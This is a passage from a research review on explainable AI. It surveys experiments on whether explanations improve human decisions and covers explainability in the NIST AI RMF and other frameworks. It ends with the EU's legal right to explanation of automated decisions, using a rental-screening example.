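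Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the strange layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before learning there was a model. Those who then saw its coefficients corrected its mistakes better than people who had seen the coefficients in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants read a note pointing out that an apartment had an unusual layout, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared. A letting agent might likewise get more from a warning that an applicant's foreign rental records are missing than from the three weights.

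This is good evidence against assuming that a visible mechanism helps everyone who sees it. It is weaker evidence against Rudin's argument, because the participants were lay people who received a fixed fee and saw each apartment briefly. A developer or auditor can study the coefficients for a week and ask why a bathroom should add $350,000 to the price of a one-bedroom apartment.

### Explanations of wrong advice

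Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier studies that reported that explanations help. Explained advice brought people's accuracy closer to the AI's, but the AI would have done better alone. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people got 51 per cent right by themselves and 75 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 87 per cent. People would have done best by agreeing with the AI every time, so an explanation that merely persuaded them to agree would have looked like a success.

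Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as good as people. Some participants decided whether beer or book reviews were positive, with help from an AI that was right 84 per cent of the time. Others answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), with help from an AI that was right 65 per cent of the time. About 100 people took part in each condition of each task.

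On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. Seeing the AI's answer and its confidence raised this to 89 per cent, better than either the people or the AI did alone. When LIME also highlighted the words that had influenced the answer, accuracy was 88 per cent. Explanations, even those a person had written or chosen, made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the tasks.

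On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the total did not change. On the book reviews, explanations of wrong answers instead improved people's accuracy by about 5 per cent. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were obvious to people, who may have learned to trust it less.

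The form of the explanation may also matter. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) recounts an experiment by Chen and colleagues (not the Chen group at Anthropic). They compared people who had no AI advice with people who saw advice alongside either highlighted inputs or similar past cases. Only the past cases improved overall accuracy, for classifying both tabular data and text. With the tabular data, people who saw highlighted inputs did worse than people who had no AI advice.

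Expertise doesn't necessarily protect people from bad advice. In a 2023 randomised trial in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge how likely it was that patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians read a description of each patient and looked at their chest X-rays. They judged two cases without AI and six with an AI model's predictions. For three of those six, the model was systematically biased. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

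Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 per cent. The table shows how far each kind of help moved it, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may therefore have helped modestly, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not make up for the loss. Jabbour said in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. For example, a clinician who sees a highlighted patch on an X-ray can spot the bias only if they realise that the patch is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

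Other trials found little benefit from explanations even without a deliberate bias. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 per cent to 87.7 per cent with AI predictions, and to 88.5 per cent when saliency maps were added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) likewise found that predictions tended to improve people's accuracy, but found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved it further.

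Some results are more encouraging. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology* reports cases in which the AI and people working without it were both wrong, but people switched to the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation. Reading a weak argument for a wrong answer can make people reconsider their own answers.

### What happens when researchers pool the experiments

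*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either comparison.

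It mattered more whether people alone were better than the AI. When they were, people working with the AI did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People identified 81 per cent of birds correctly alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They judged 55 per cent of hotel reviews correctly alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust advice about it. If so, an explanation will help most when the reader knows enough to judge the reasons in it.

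An average seems too weak a basis for Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that researchers may want to pay less attention to explanations. Results differed between experiments far more than chance would explain, and explanations that help in some settings and do harm in others could average out to no effect. They acknowledge that they had too few studies to test whether, for example, explanations work better with some types of AI.

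*Explain To Decide* summarises an earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which covered 44 studies from nine papers and found that explanations were more effective with text than with tabular data. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people without AI, but not better than people who received the advice alone. Citing only the first comparison therefore credits explanations with a benefit that came mostly from the advice.

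### When a language model writes the explanation

Most of these experiments used highlights, charts or coefficients. A language model can write reasons in prose, which might be easier to use but also more persuasive than it should be.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 320 people made predictions from census or student data. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw explanations ranging from neutral to extremely persuasive. The explanations did not change the accuracy of people's predictions. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but the most persuasive explanations did not increase this further, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing.

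Explanations did much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used LSAT questions and a model that was right 60 per cent of the time. People who saw only the model's predictions got 48.5 per cent of the questions right. With explanations from human experts they got 55.5 per cent right, and with explanations from a language model 72.5 per cent. This last group followed 89.2 per cent of the correct predictions and answered correctly after 47.5 per cent of the wrong ones, the highest rates of any group. Putting these rates into the formula above gives the 72.5 per cent (0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475).

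People hope explanations will produce this result, but the published statistics imply only about 20 participants in each condition. The task may also have been unusually suitable. An explanation of an LSAT answer is an argument about the question, so a careful reader can check it without knowing anything about the model, which isn't possible with a saliency map or a list of attributions. That may be why prose helped here but not with the census data, which gave readers little to reason through.

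The format of an explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 physicians to diagnose radiology cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output: a standard answer, a list of possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. According to HealthManagement's *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, physicians who saw step-by-step reasoning made the most accurate diagnoses and relied on the AI more appropriately. The list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Each group had only 23 to 30 physicians, so the ranking of the formats needs confirmation.

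Several other studies of language-model explanations measured people's opinions of the explanations, not the decisions people made. In *Mind the XAI Gap* (2025), non-experts rated the clarity of a language model's explanations at 1.05 and LIME's at −0.30, on a scale from −3 to 3. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), 128 people saw seven charts and heatmaps from explanation methods, with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding of the model by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust in its predictions by 0.26 points. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most.

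These gains may have little to do with understanding. Truss and colleagues did not test whether anyone could predict the models or notice a mistake. Their prompt also told GPT-5.6 Sol to end by describing how the chart helps real users and to mention any improvements in accuracy, so the text for a model that inspects circuit boards reported that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. That is a good reason to trust the system more, even for a reader who doesn't understand the heatmap.

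### Different people, same explanation

Tailoring makes sense only if people respond differently to the same explanation. Ehsan and Riedl's *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) discusses a case study that showed signs of this. People who knew the technical side of computing differed from others in how understandable they found explanations and how much confidence the explanations gave them. A later study by Ehsan and colleagues, *The Who in XAI*, compared people with and without a background in AI. Truss and colleagues report that both groups put unwarranted faith in numerical explanations and found uses for explanations that the designers had not intended. Technical training may therefore change what people take from an explanation without making them suitably sceptical of it.

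People's preferences are also a poor guide to what helps them. Nimmo and colleagues cite work by Szymanski and colleagues in which previous experience affected both which format people preferred and how well they understood the explanation. Lay users preferred visual explanations but understood them significantly less well than written ones. Szymanski, Conati and colleagues later studied combinations of pictures and text for people who get health recommendations from an app, in *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*.

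In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians, who worked in radiology, internal medicine or emergency medicine, eight chest X-rays each, with advice from a simulated AI assistant. A "local" explanation marked the part of the image that supported the advice. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* describes the "global" explanation as showing similar images from earlier cases, though this too concerned a single diagnosis. When the advice was correct, physicians made more accurate diagnoses with local explanations than with global ones. Prinster and colleagues concluded that the type of explanation affected both performance and trust, even when physicians were unaware of it. Paul Yi, one of the researchers, warned in a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release that relying too much on the computer is a problem "because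 AI is not always right".

### Direct tests of tailoring

The best evidence for fitting explanations to personal traits comes from a tutoring program that gives students hints and can explain why it gave them. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), students who opened the explanations were more willing to receive hints in future. But students with a low need for cognition, who don't much enjoy mental effort, needed encouragement to look at the explanations. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, redesigned the explanations for students low in both need for cognition and conscientiousness. Earlier work had found that such students seldom ask for explanations but would benefit from them. The personalised versions led these students to use the explanations more, understand the hints better and learn more.

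This trial is valuable because it measured learning as well as satisfaction, and the researchers had a specific reason to expect a benefit. But its scope is narrow, because the personalisation helped with the program's main problem, which was that some students ignored its explanations. A rejected tenant who wants to know what went wrong will probably read her letter whatever her personality.

Nimmo and colleagues found much less reason to consider such traits. They compared participants' age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits with how they used, understood and trusted the system that flagged toxic comments. Only age and openness to new ideas reliably predicted scores on the test of understanding. Scores fell by about one point out of 15 for every 20 years of age, and by about half a point for each additional point on the seven-point openness scale. Personality and age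 together accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in scores. The researchers conclude that lay users may be much more alike than different.

Their experiment does not directly test tailoring, because everyone received the same kind of explanation, LIME's list of influential words. To justify tailoring by a trait, researchers have to show that people who differ in that trait do better with different explanations. Suppose older people understand every kind of explanation slightly less well, but the same kind suits everyone best. Age would then predict understanding but give no reason to tailor. Conversely, a trait could have no overall effect on understanding and still justify tailoring, if one explanation suits people who have it and another suits people who don't. About 95 per cent of Nimmo and colleagues' participants also rated their experience of AI between 1 and 4 on a ten-point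 scale, so the results give little evidence about whether a data scientist and a tenant need different explanations.

Language models make it easy to write a different explanation for every reader, but there is little evidence on whether this helps. *ProfileXAI* (2025) adapts explanations of medical predictions to machine-learning engineers, experts in the field and non-technical users. Its satisfaction scores came from a language model simulating the user, so they don't show how any of these people would respond. In *Less or More* (2025), 44 participants watched videos of everyday situations and received recommendations on a simulated smartwatch, with explanations that varied in structure and in whether they adapted to the situation. The study measured how participants perceived the recommendations and explanations. Truss and colleagues also measured perceptions, and their prompt asked for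 a single text to suit non-technical users, engineers and decision-makers.

None of these studies tests whether people make better decisions with an explanation written for their own role than with one written for someone else's. This would be fairly easy to test with the rental model. Researchers could randomly give letting agents either the agent's explanation or the developer's, plant errors in some of the files, and count how many the agents caught. They could also give applicants either the applicant's letter or the agent's note and check whether the applicants knew what to do next.

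Until someone runs trials like this, the case for tailoring by role rests mostly on logic. An applicant and a developer need different facts, whatever their psychology, because they make different decisions. Readers who face the same decision need largely the same facts, and tailoring by personality can change only their presentation. This probably helps less, and the company must also measure or guess each person's traits. The tutoring trial shows that it can be worthwhile when a particular trait stops people from using an explanation. Gleaves and Broniatowski's experiment with "The Bottom Line" suggests the simpler approach of telling every reader what the output means. Fuzzy-trace theory, the psychological basis for NIST's advice on tailoring, predicts that this should help most people.

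### How well do these results apply outside the laboratory?

Most participants faced only minor consequences for mistakes. Bansal and colleagues paid people 5 cents for each review they judged correctly, plus a bonus for high accuracy, and the task took about 13 minutes. Jabbour's clinicians reasoned as they do at work, but about written cases, so no patient could be harmed. With a real patient waiting, a doctor might examine an explanation more carefully or might have no time to look at it.

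Errors were also unusually common in these experiments. Half of the predictions that Jabbour's clinicians saw came from the biased model, and Bansal's AI was wrong on about one review in six. In ordinary use, someone may see hundreds of good recommendations before a bad one, and by then may have stopped reading the explanations. The experiments were also too short to show whether explanations help people learn a system's weaknesses over months.

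Nearly all of these experiments studied people who make decisions with advice from an AI system. They didn't test whether a letter that explains a rejection well makes an applicant more likely to find a mistake in her file and get it corrected, or whether explanations help auditors find discrimination faster. The disappointing results for decision support are therefore not evidence against using explanations for those purposes.

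### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller thinks part of the problem is that a system usually recommends an answer and then justifies it, so people must either accept the justification or work out the arguments against the answer themselves. He proposes "evaluative AI" in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). In this approach, the person considers several options and the system provides evidence for and against each, without having to recommend one.

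One way to measure such evidence is its weight:

weight = log [P(evidence if the option is right) / P(evidence if it is wrong)]

Suppose 10 per cent of good tenants and 30 per cent of bad ones have a late payment on record. A late payment then has a weight of ln(0.10/0.30), or about −1.1, as evidence that someone will be a good tenant. If 60 per cent of good tenants and 40 per cent of bad ones have an income of at least 2.5 times the rent, that income has a weight of about +0.4. The letting agent would see both figures, or a plain-language version of them, but no verdict. If she knew that the late payment was a billing error, she could disregard it and still use the income figure.

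Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, compared this approach with recommendations and with explanations given without a recommendation. People made more accurate decisions with the weighted evidence and relied less on the AI, but under-reliance, which means rejecting the AI's view when it is right, rose slightly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) offers some indirect support. In its fact-checking experiment, the 208 participants overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as the most useful information, regardless of whether the AI was right or whether they had also seen an explanation. People who said they relied less on the AI were more likely to use the evidence.

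Designers can't assume that showing more than one answer will make people think harder. Bansal and colleagues tried explaining the AI's two most likely answers, either always or only when its confidence was low. In the second version, people agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their answers were not significantly more accurate. People can doubt an answer without knowing the right one. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, the list of possible diagnoses made doctors *more* likely to follow wrong suggestions. Neither result refutes Miller's proposal, because a list of options is not the same as evidence against each of them.

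Evaluative AI also takes more work to use. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that people may prefer a simple recommendation, and that the extra effort makes most sense when the stakes are at least moderate and the decision-maker has time. Miller himself accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions at scale. A letting agent with 300 applications for one flat is unlikely to weigh the evidence on each, but a manager reviewing a disputed rejection could.

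## What place do these properties have in frameworks for trustworthy AI?

The experiments give little reason to think that adding an explanation will by itself improve people's decisions, yet the best-known frameworks for trustworthy AI all include explainability in some form. In the AI RMF, it is half of one characteristic out of seven. NIST lists these characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- *valid and reliable*: it does what it is meant to do, and keeps doing it
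- *safe*: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment
- *secure and resilient*: it withstands attacks and recovers from faults
- *accountable and transparent*: people can get information about it, and someone answers for its results
- *explainable and interpretable*
- *privacy-enhanced*: it protects people's data and their control over it
- *fair, with harmful bias managed*

In NIST's diagram, "valid and reliable" is the base for the other characteristics because NIST considers it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. So no explanation can make a rental model trustworthy if it predicts badly. "Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box because it relates to all the others, while "explainable and interpretable" has no special position. Transparency also covers far more than explanation, including design decisions, training data, intended uses, and who decided to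 deploy the system.

The initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, from March 2022, listed explainability and interpretability as separate "socio-technical" characteristics and transparency as a guiding principle, like fairness and accountability. The final version still defines explainability and interpretability separately but combines them into a single characteristic. An organisation can therefore report on that characteristic with evidence for only one of the two, such as a printout of coefficients.

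### Trade-offs without thresholds

NIST warns that interpretability can conflict with privacy and with predictive accuracy. As an example of the privacy conflict, suppose the rental company wants to show the letting agent how similar tenants turned out. The most informative comparison might be with first-time renters who had one late payment and an income near 2.5 times the rent. If there were only three, the agent might recognise one. A common safeguard, k-anonymity, requires each person in the data to be indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. If k were 20, the company might have to report on all first-time renters, and the agent would learn less about this applicant.

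Suppose a neural network would make 100 fewer errors than the formula in 10,000 applications. A test can measure that gain in accuracy, but not whether it is worth giving up a formula that applicants and auditors can check. NIST says the answer depends on "the values at play in the relevant context" and wants organisations to justify their choice openly. It sets no minimum level for explainability or any other characteristic, leaving people to judge which measures and thresholds to use.

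A single minimum threshold would make little sense for both a spam filter and a model that helps to set prison sentences. But without one, organisations usually choose the threshold they have to meet. NIST recommends consulting a broad set of interested parties. In its comments on the August 2022 draft, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) went further, asking for affected communities to be key decision-makers, with protections they could act on.

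NIST describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", but also accepts that all seven characteristics seldom apply in every setting. Both can be true if a characteristic counts as weak only when it falls short of what the setting requires. An opaque machine that sorts post by postal code could then be trustworthy, even though an equally opaque and accurate rental model might not be.

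### From policy to a decision

The second part of the framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. According to NIST, governing applies to all of an organisation's risk management, while the other three apply to particular systems and stages of their development. An online companion, the Playbook, suggests actions for each function.

NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook's chapter on policy, describes a typical way to score a system's risk by multiplying the impact of a failure by its likelihood. Suppose the rental company uses scales from 1 to 5 and gives wrongful rejection an impact of 4 and a likelihood of 3, for a score of 12. Software that sorts repair requests might score 2 × 3 = 6. The company could decide to test explanations on affected people for every system that scores 10 or more, but it would have to choose that threshold itself. NIST also suggests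 policies that let people contest results and opt out.

To map a system's risks, an organisation establishes what the system is for and where it will operate. This context also gives the system's output its meaning. Under subcategory MAP 2.2, NIST wants the organisation to document the system's knowledge limits and how people will use and oversee the output. The rental company would record that its database lacks foreign rental histories and that the lettings manager can overrule a rejection.

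In the measure function, an organization gathers evidence about each characteristic, and in the manage function it uses that evidence to make decisions. The first step in NIST's *Manage* is to determine whether the system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should go ahead. If the rental company discovers that its model accepts some people with no income, it could add a minimum income requirement, have staff check every acceptance, or abandon the model.

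### MEASURE 2.9 and the rental model

The AI RMF deals with explanation most directly in subcategory MEASURE 2.9, which calls for the model to be "explained, validated, and documented" and for people to interpret its output in context. NIST's *Measure*, another chapter of the Playbook, lists eleven suggested actions for this subcategory.

One of NIST's suggestions is to use "inherently explainable" models when possible, such as decision trees, rule-based models and generalised additive models. This is close to the position of Rudin, whose paper NIST cites, but NIST does not rule out black boxes. For those it suggests using several explanation methods and testing the results for fidelity (another word for faithfulness), consistency and robustness, because explanations "may not accurately summarize complex systems". It does not say how to choose when the methods disagree, as they often do.

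The table applies six of the suggestions to the rental company, assuming it has done only what its note to the auditor describes.

| Suggested action | What the company has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Use an inherently explainable model if possible | A logistic regression, which belongs to a family of models NIST names | Nothing |
| Document the model, its data, its uses and its decision thresholds | The weights, training data, earlier versions and the 0.70 cut-off | A reason for choosing 0.70 |
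| Report performance and errors for different groups | Some applicants' ages and nationalities | The comparison |
| Test explanations for fidelity | Numbers that anyone can check against the formula | A routine for checking letters again when the weights change |
| Test explanations on users and affected people | A letter and an agent's note | Any test with real readers |
| Test for changes in the model over time | A year of decisions | A check on whether the scores still predict who pays |

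The company can count how many accepted tenants fell behind with the rent, but it never learns whether the people it rejected would have paid. This means it can't compare rates of wrongful rejection for young and older applicants, only their overall rejection rates. To estimate the wrongful rejections, it would need outside data or would have to accept some applicants below the cut-off and see whether they paid.

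Explaining and validating a model can also reveal different faults. If nearly all past tenants had an income, a test on their records would not reveal a fault in how the model treats people without one, but someone reading the formula could find it quickly. Nobody can tell from the formula alone, though, whether the weight of 0.6 on rental history still fits this year's tenants.

MEASURE 2.8, on transparency and accountability, also covers what happens after people receive explanations. NIST suggests testing explanations with operators, decision-makers and the people affected by the decisions, and keeping statistics on overrides, complaints and response times. If 1,000 rejected applicants receive letters and none reports an error in their file, the files may all be correct, but the company should also check whether applicants understand that they can report errors.

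The Playbook uses terms less consistently than the AI RMF's definitions do, since it also lists interpretability as a property of *explanations*. A team that wants to use NIST's definitions has to write its own tests for whether people understand what an output means.

### Do organisations take these steps?

It is hard to tell how many organisations follow this advice, because the framework is voluntary and they do not have to report on it. The software company SAS publishes a workflow based on the Playbook that companies can use as a template. The workflow includes questions for planning a model's tests, but developers need not document their answers.

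For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from around 30 organisations and found that most explanation methods in use served engineers debugging a model rather than the people affected by the model. In a 2024 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 40 per cent of respondents named explainability as a key risk of adopting generative AI, but only 17 per cent said they were working to reduce it.

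Documentation is also uneven. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. None of these studies measured compliance with MEASURE 2.9, and all are at least two years old, but they suggest that organisations start with the work that helps their own engineers.

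### Generative AI and the revision of the framework

In July 2024, under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, NIST published a Generative AI Profile, which applies the AI RMF to systems that produce text, images and other content. For MEASURE 2.9, the profile suggests explanation techniques for these systems. A developer can change part of a prompt and see whether the answer changes, remove words to see which ones mattered, or train a smaller model to imitate the large one. The profile also extends the documentation to include fine-tuning, human feedback during training, and any documents the system retrieves before it answers.

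The rental company could use the first of these techniques on a chatbot that both assesses files and writes the letters. It would submit the applicant's file twice, once with the late phone bill and once without it. If the chatbot rejected her and cited late payments both times, the company would know that the second letter was false and have good reason to doubt the first.

The profile also warns about confabulation, NIST's term for false content that a system presents with confidence. A system may invent logic or citations that appear to support its answer, which can lead people to trust the answer more. This warning shows more clearly than anything in the AI RMF itself that explanations can create risk as well as reduce it.

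In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed NIST to revise the AI RMF to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, but not to explainability. The plan also called for research on interpretability, meaning how advanced models work internally, because developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output.

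In April 2026, NIST announced work on a profile for critical infrastructure. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note for the profile, keeps the AI RMF's characteristics and lists explainability among the sector's "stringent requirements", together with deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same output), graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. This is stronger language than the AI RMF uses for organisations in general. One of the note's examples is a diagnostic assistant that behaves deterministically and provides rationales that people can trace and audit. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random would need changes to meet the requirement for deterministic behaviour.

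NIST is also drafting a standard for documenting datasets and models, which it plans to submit to the US committee that takes part in ISO/IEC's work on AI. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the AI RMF, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST and other US federal agencies began using in place of "AI" in autumn 2026.

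### Where other frameworks put explainability

The OECD makes transparency and explainability one of its five principles for trustworthy AI, on the same level as accountability and as robustness, security and safety.

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI included "explicability" as one of four ethical principles in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), alongside respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm and fairness. Explainability also appears in the group's seven practical requirements, as part of transparency. The other parts of transparency are traceability, which means keeping records of data and decisions, and communication, which includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. The group accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a black box produced an output, and in such cases it wanted other safeguards, such as traceability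 and auditability. It also said that how much explanation is needed depends on how serious an error would be.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) treats explainability as something an organisation manages. The standard covers the organisation's policies, responsibilities and reviews, and does not certify individual AI systems. The organisation assesses its risks and its systems' effects on people, selects controls, and justifies leaving out any control on the standard's main list. Some of these controls concern technical documentation and information for users. A separate annex lists "transparency and explainability" as an objective that an organisation might adopt.

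These differences would matter to a rental company that used a neural network to screen applicants. Under the OECD principle, the main test is whether a rejected applicant can understand and challenge her result. Under the EU guidelines, good records and an independent audit could partly make up for a missing explanation. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company could in principle obtain a certificate without explaining individual rejections, if it had assessed the risk and justified that choice. The certificate would be evidence that someone in the company is responsible for these decisions, but the applicant would still need to ask what those decisions were.

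### Does explanation make a system trustworthy?

NIST expects transparency to increase confidence in a system by helping people understand it, but confidence should increase only if the system is good. A successful explanation should sometimes reduce trust, as when it shows that the rental model accepts people with no income. NIST acknowledges that a transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair, and values transparency partly because it is hard to tell whether an opaque system has these faults.

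Whether a convincing explanation is a reason to trust a system depends on how likely an unsound system is to come with an equally convincing one. Suppose half of all scoring systems are sound, and 90 per cent of sound systems and 80 per cent of unsound ones come with convincing explanations. A convincing explanation then raises the probability that a system is sound from 50 per cent to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. If 90 per cent of sound systems but only 10 per cent of unsound ones pass an independent audit, passing raises the probability to 90 per cent. These numbers are invented, but companies do choose the wording of their explanations, and developers have built discriminatory classifiers that looked harmless when explained with LIME and SHAP. A faithful explanation that outsiders can check is much better evidence, because it is more likely to expose an unsound system.

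Testing can also justify trust without an explanation of the mechanism. London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it was effective. London thinks demanding explanations at the expense of accuracy could harm patients.

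The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2026), a US bank regulator, published a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of AI, mainly generative systems and agents that can act on their own. It suggests stronger controls where failure or misuse would have worse consequences. Risk therefore depends on more than complexity, and a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The framework has 16 components, including testing, documentation, independent challenge and transparency, but no separate one for explainability.

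The comparison with medicines works only if the tests resemble the system's actual use. The pneumonia model did well on hospital records despite its error about asthma. A doctor could spot that error by reading the model. A randomised trial might also have exposed it, but some patients could have died. Drugs also stay chemically the same after approval, whereas a company can retrain a model every month. Each new version may need fresh tests.

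Testing misses some faults even when the results are excellent, such as a late payment that the phone company recorded by mistake. One false entry barely affects the model's overall accuracy, and probably only the applicant can recognise it, if someone tells her that the payment counted against her.

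## What explanations does the law require, and for whom?

Voluntary frameworks let a company decide whether to tell an applicant that a late payment counted against her, but several laws require explanations. The European Union (EU) gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, and US lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. Under other rules, information goes to businesses that use AI systems and to bank examiners. None of the main provisions defines explainability or interpretability, so lawyers have to work out what a company must explain from the provisions' wording and from court rulings.

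### People affected by automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies can still make such decisions when a contract makes them necessary or the person has consented, but the person can then give their point of view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and to know the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

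Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The GDPR mentions "an explanation of the decision" only in recital 71, and recitals guide how a law is interpreted but aren't binding. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR gave people no right to have a particular decision explained. But in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 15(1)(h) does give people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of its result.

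The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The company later sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But the score indicated very good credit, so it could not explain the refusal.

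An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK had not received enough information. Dun & Bradstreet still told her nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, rejected her request to enforce it. She went to court again, and the new court appointed an expert, who listed what she should receive: the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. So that she could check this information, the company would also have to give her a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

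The CJEU set a different standard, under which Dun & Bradstreet must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because people cannot easily understand them. The company must provide an explanation even if its model is complicated. The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court might accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the judgment does not use the term or require this form.

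The court reasoned that people need an explanation because they cannot contest a decision effectively without knowing the reasons for it. It also compared translations of the GDPR, in which "meaningful" information becomes "useful" in Dutch and "relevant" in Romanian, and decided that these meanings complement each other. Accurate information can therefore fail to meet the legal requirement if the recipient can't use it.

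The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful, so a plausible account of some other procedure is not enough. The Austrian court also asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation herself, and the CJEU did not require that. She can check her personal data under another part of Article 15, but she may have to rely on a regulator or a court to find out whether the model used the data as the company describes.

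Dun & Bradstreet had argued that further disclosure would reveal a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this argument must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. Tomsett and colleagues' proposal similarly gives people different levels of access, but under the ruling the company doesn't make the final decision about who sees what.

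### What the ruling means for the rental applicant

The rental applicant first has to show that she was subject to an automated decision. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 CJEU ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. So if a landlord buys scores from a screening firm and nearly always follows them, the firm owes the applicant an explanation.

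Her position is weaker if a lettings manager genuinely reconsiders every file, because Article 22 may then not apply. Article 15(1)(h) guarantees information about the logic "at least" where Article 22 applies. This gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer. After the SCHUFA ruling, however, a reviewer who approves whatever the model recommends should not be enough to avoid the duty to provide that information.

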